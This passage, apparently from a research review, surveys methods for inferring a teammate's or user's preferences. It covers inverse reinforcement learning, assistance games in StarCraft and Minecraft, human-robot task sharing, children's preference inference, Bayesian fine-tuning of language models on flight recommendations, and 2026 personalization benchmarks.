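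The Medic's actions depend on its beliefs about the Explorer, which the observer can't see, so the method reconstructs those beliefs first. It starts with a short list of plausible reward functions for the Explorer and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight the Medic would have given each one after every step. It then infers the Medic's own reward function by IRL, assuming that the Medic acted on those beliefs. The same procedure, with the roles reversed, gives the Explorer's reward function.

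With 16 recorded missions of 25 steps each, the method recovered the weights only roughly. The Medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating and 0.03 for waiting, out of a total of 1. The method estimated 0.26 and 0.23 when the list included the true reward functions, and 0.28 and 0.26 when it didn't. Waiting probably looks valuable because the Medic has to wait for the Explorer before it can evacuate anyone. An observer who knew the Explorer's true rewards did no better, with estimates of 0.25 and 0.27, so the reconstructed beliefs were not the main source of error.

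Wu and colleagues also compared behaviour, using a measure on which the true rewards score zero. The Explorer's inferred rewards scored 0.03 and 0.04, while the opposite of its true rewards scored 0.32. So the method reproduced the Explorer's behaviour closely, although it estimated the weight for evacuating at 0.17 or 0.30 instead of 0.50. It reproduced the Medic's behaviour less closely, scoring 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the opposite rewards. When the method assumed that each member believed its teammate's rewards were the opposite of the true ones, the estimates never settled.

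In 2025, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, turned from observing a team to joining one. Their learner has to help agents whose reward it never sees. To avoid solving a new MDP for every candidate θ, it prepares a library in advance. It trains stand-in agents with many different reward parameters θⱼ and records what each observes (oⱼ) and does (aⱼ). When it later sees an unknown agent do a after observing o, it estimates the likelihood as

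P(o, a | θ) ∝ Σⱼ wⱼ(θ) K((o, a), (oⱼ, aⱼ)).

K is a bell curve that peaks when the two situations and actions are alike. The weights wⱼ(θ) add up to 1 and favour stand-ins whose parameters are close to θ. The learner multiplies these likelihoods as usual, then passes an average estimate of θ to a policy it has already trained to work with any θ. Zhang and colleagues prove that using the single most probable θ could lead to the wrong policy, much as it would have led A to book the wrong slot after one morning proposal.

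The main tests of the learner used six battle maps from the video game StarCraft. The unknown agents' rewards combined two aims, keeping their own side healthy and damaging the enemy. On one map, the learner joined 11 kinds of unknown agent in turn and earned an average team reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, an agent that always plays aggressively. The learner had the highest score with nine of the 11. Its largest advantage came with a team that was half cautious and half balanced, where it earned 1.98 and the best alternative there earned 1.21. With purely aggressive partners, the aggressive agent did better, 3.88 to 3.73, because it did not need to learn their preferences.

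In a simpler chasing game, the unknown agents' rewards changed every 20 training periods, and the learner adapted within 5 to 10 periods. Team reward was the main measure throughout. Plots of the posterior on two StarCraft maps also showed it concentrated near the true θ.

The conditions favoured inference because the learner knew which two aims made up the reward and had to find only the balance between them. *Collaborative AI Teaming in Unknown Environments via Active Goal Deduction* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also assumes that unknown agents are "logical decision-makers" whose behaviour maximises their reward. Software trained to maximise a reward nearly satisfies this assumption, but people often don't.

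### People as teammates

*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) studies a robot that learns which part of a shared job its partner would rather do. For example, someone unloading a dishwasher may want to handle the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot. The team's reward is the sum of a task reward, the robot's reward and the person's reward, and the robot has to learn only the person's. In the simulated version, the robot and a partner cleared away three types of object, some of which were too heavy for one of them to lift alone. The robot knew the four numbers in the partner's reward function but not which action each belonged to, which left 24 hypotheses.

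The robot models people as noisily rational, judging each action by the reward the team would get if the robot then did its part perfectly. One version of the robot maximises expected reward under its posterior. Another adds a bonus for moving to situations in which the person's next action could be very informative. For comparison, the researchers used a pragmatic robot, which expects people to teach, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning method that learns one reward function for the whole team.

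In 100 simulated set-ups, the robots generally did best with partners who behaved as they expected. The pragmatic robot did best when its partner taught. The optimistic robots did best with an optimistic partner, and also with an error-free partner that matched neither model and treated all of the robot's actions as equally likely. The bonus for information made no significant difference, though it lowered the reward in the first round.

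Five people then worked with each robot for three rounds. In the last round, the teams earned the following shares of the best possible reward:

| Robot | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimistic, with a bonus for information | 86% |
| Optimistic | 72% |
| Standard IRL | 62% |
| Pragmatic | 48% |

The pragmatic robot's low score suggests that these people were not teaching the way it expected. But the sample was too small for statistical tests, and the researchers ran none. One participant scoring 70 percentage points lower with one robot than with another would account for the whole gap between the top two rows. Like the simulations, the pilot measured team reward, but participants also rated how well each robot seemed to have learned their preferences. They gave the highest rating to the robot with the information bonus.

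*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger hypothesis space. Its assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a block-building game, from a plan that only the person can see. This is an assistance game in which θ is the plan. The site has 1,100 cells, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

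No computer could list that many hypotheses, but the assistant needs only 11,000 probabilities. The team's reward is 1 for a correct block and -1 for a wrong one, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probability that its type belongs in that cell. A neural network predicts these probabilities, and what the person will do next, from everything that has happened so far. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible continuations and pick a good action. Training on thousands of simulated games in which the plan is known pushes the network's predictions towards the posterior, so the assistant doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

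A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at the same task. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the algorithm quickly learned to do almost nothing. Predicting θ separately from choosing actions avoided this problem.

The new assistant reduced the number of blocks a simulated builder had to place or break from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced the number only to 241.

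The human study had 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with an experienced human player. They didn't know which helper they had. On average, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Some were impressed by how it handled corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others of the same kind, as one would expect of an assistant that has learned how houses are usually built.

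The study measured effort saved and perceived helpfulness, so it doesn't show how accurately the assistant inferred the plans. It does give unusually direct evidence about behaviour models, because Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared how well eight models predicted people's actions. The score was cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each action a person took, so lower is better. For people building alone, a reward-maximising model with some randomness, which approximates noisy-rational choice, scored 12.23. That is worse than guessing evenly among the game's 20,000 or so actions, which would score about 9.9.

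A model that imitated the recorded people scored 1.89, but it finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Adding planning to the imitation model raised its score to 1.98 and its progress to 75%. Assistants trained with this kind of simulated builder worked best across the other models, while those trained with reward-maximising builders worked worst. Noisy-rational choice described people poorly in a building task of up to 1,500 steps, though it has fewer ways to go wrong when B only picks between two slots.

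### People as learners

People also have to infer what their teammates want, and psychologists have tested whether they do it by working backwards through a model of choice. Someone who reasons this way should pay attention to the options the other person turned down. Suppose B picks a morning from a calendar with nine free mornings and one free afternoon. With β = 2, that choice multiplies the odds of θ = +1 over θ = 0 by only 1.1. With one free morning and nine free afternoons, it would multiply them by 4.5.

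*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people can have their own preferences, and that by preschool age they infer a person's preferences from choices that would be unlikely if the person were picking at random. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) showed that a simple economic model of choice, inverted with Bayes' rule, matches such inferences in several experiments. According to the same review, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) validated the approach with adults in more complex settings.

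*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* tested a related skill in a brain-scanning experiment. Participants watched two others play three slot machines that paid out food, without seeing what came out. They knew both players' preferences, and only one player shared their tastes. Copying works only with a player of similar tastes. Participants instead worked out from the players' choices which foods each machine probably contained, and a model of this inference explained their behaviour better than imitation did. They knew θ and had to infer the outcomes, but this relies on the same link between preferences and choices as inferring θ.

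These studies measure how closely a model matches people's inferences, not whether those inferences are correct. A person can use the right evidence and update in the right direction, but by much less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Language models

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested people and language models on the same task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of these features, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes 625 combinations of weights, or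 624 without the one where every weight is 0.

The test measures how well users' choices are predicted. It would be unfair to also require identifying each user's weights, because a user whose weights are all 0 or ±0.5 chooses exactly like one whose weights are twice as large. There are 80 such pairs among the 624 users, so even unlimited data would not be enough to distinguish every user.

The standard for comparison was a Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts with a uniform prior and applies Bayes' rule exactly. It predicted 58% of choices correctly after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Asking the models to reason step by step, describing the flights in numbers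 or extending the interaction to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. All of these models are now well behind the strongest ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39% to 47%. The improvement was statistically significant, but they too fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on two sets of recorded conversations. In one set, the assistant always gave the correct answer. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations and was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

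| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% → 37% | 36% → 38% | 37% → 37% |
| Correct answers | 50% → 61% | 48% → 62% | 43% → 53% |
| Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57% → 76% | 57% → 75% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, than from a teacher that always gave the correct answer. This is probably because the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn a rule for producing it, but the Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far. After training on these guesses, the models matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations about 80% of the time. They also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian model would be hard to write down.

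Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant doesn't prove that a model has anything like a posterior over θ. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026), the newest study of this question, looked inside the trained models, chiefly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers agreed with that assistant in 84% of cases, and the version trained on correct answers did so in 69%.

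The researchers first trained probes, linear functions that estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each preference from the model's internal activity. The probes succeeded with both trained versions from the middle layers onwards, and were more accurate for the Bayesian-trained one. After four rounds, that version's beliefs about θ differed from the correct posterior by a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the other version. This is the closest these language-model studies come to measuring recovery of θ, although it measures beliefs about θ and not whether they are true.

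A model might contain such beliefs without using them. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for low prices, and blended that average into its activity during other conversations. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should, and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained version passed 77% of these tests, with the two kinds of test weighted equally, while the version trained on correct answers passed 52%, close to chance.

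They also fed the beliefs that the probes had found into the formula for expected utility, to see what a perfect decision-maker would recommend based on them. This raised the Bayesian-trained version's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so it was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. Agreement rose from 69% to 78% for the version trained on correct answers, which therefore had both worse beliefs and a weaker link between its beliefs and its recommendations. The Bayesian-trained version still doesn't work exactly like a textbook Bayesian model. Changing its beliefs at a single point in the network had no effect, which suggests that it stores them in many places.

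### Preferences over many sessions

Five weekly meetings span little more than a month. Several benchmarks from 2026 test assistants on longer histories. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) gives an assistant the record of a user's earlier requests to other software, and the assistant must fill in a detail the user has left out. If someone has repeatedly chosen affordable options of different kinds, the assistant should infer that the next booking should be affordable too. The benchmark has 4,695 such cases from 459 histories and measures how well the assistant predicts choices. The paper also proposes a method that generates guesses about the user, verifies them and refines them from session to session. Most of the method's advantage came from the verification.

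*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests an assistant with 60 simulated users over 60 sessions each. The assistant must solve mathematics and programming problems correctly while learning how each user likes answers presented. This comes closer to measuring team reward, because an answer in the right style is of little use if it is wrong. However, another language model simulates the users, and an assistant might learn that model's habits more easily than a person's.

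These tests have only recently begun to cover changing preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark published in August, lists seven earlier benchmarks in which assistants have to work out what a user wants, and in all seven the user's preferences stay fixed throughout a task. *AcCoRD* covers users whose preferences change during a task. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests whether assistants keep following preferences over long conversations, names changing preferences and synthetic data as limitations of its benchmark. It suggests following real users of a language model over time, which would provide stronger evidence than simulated users can.
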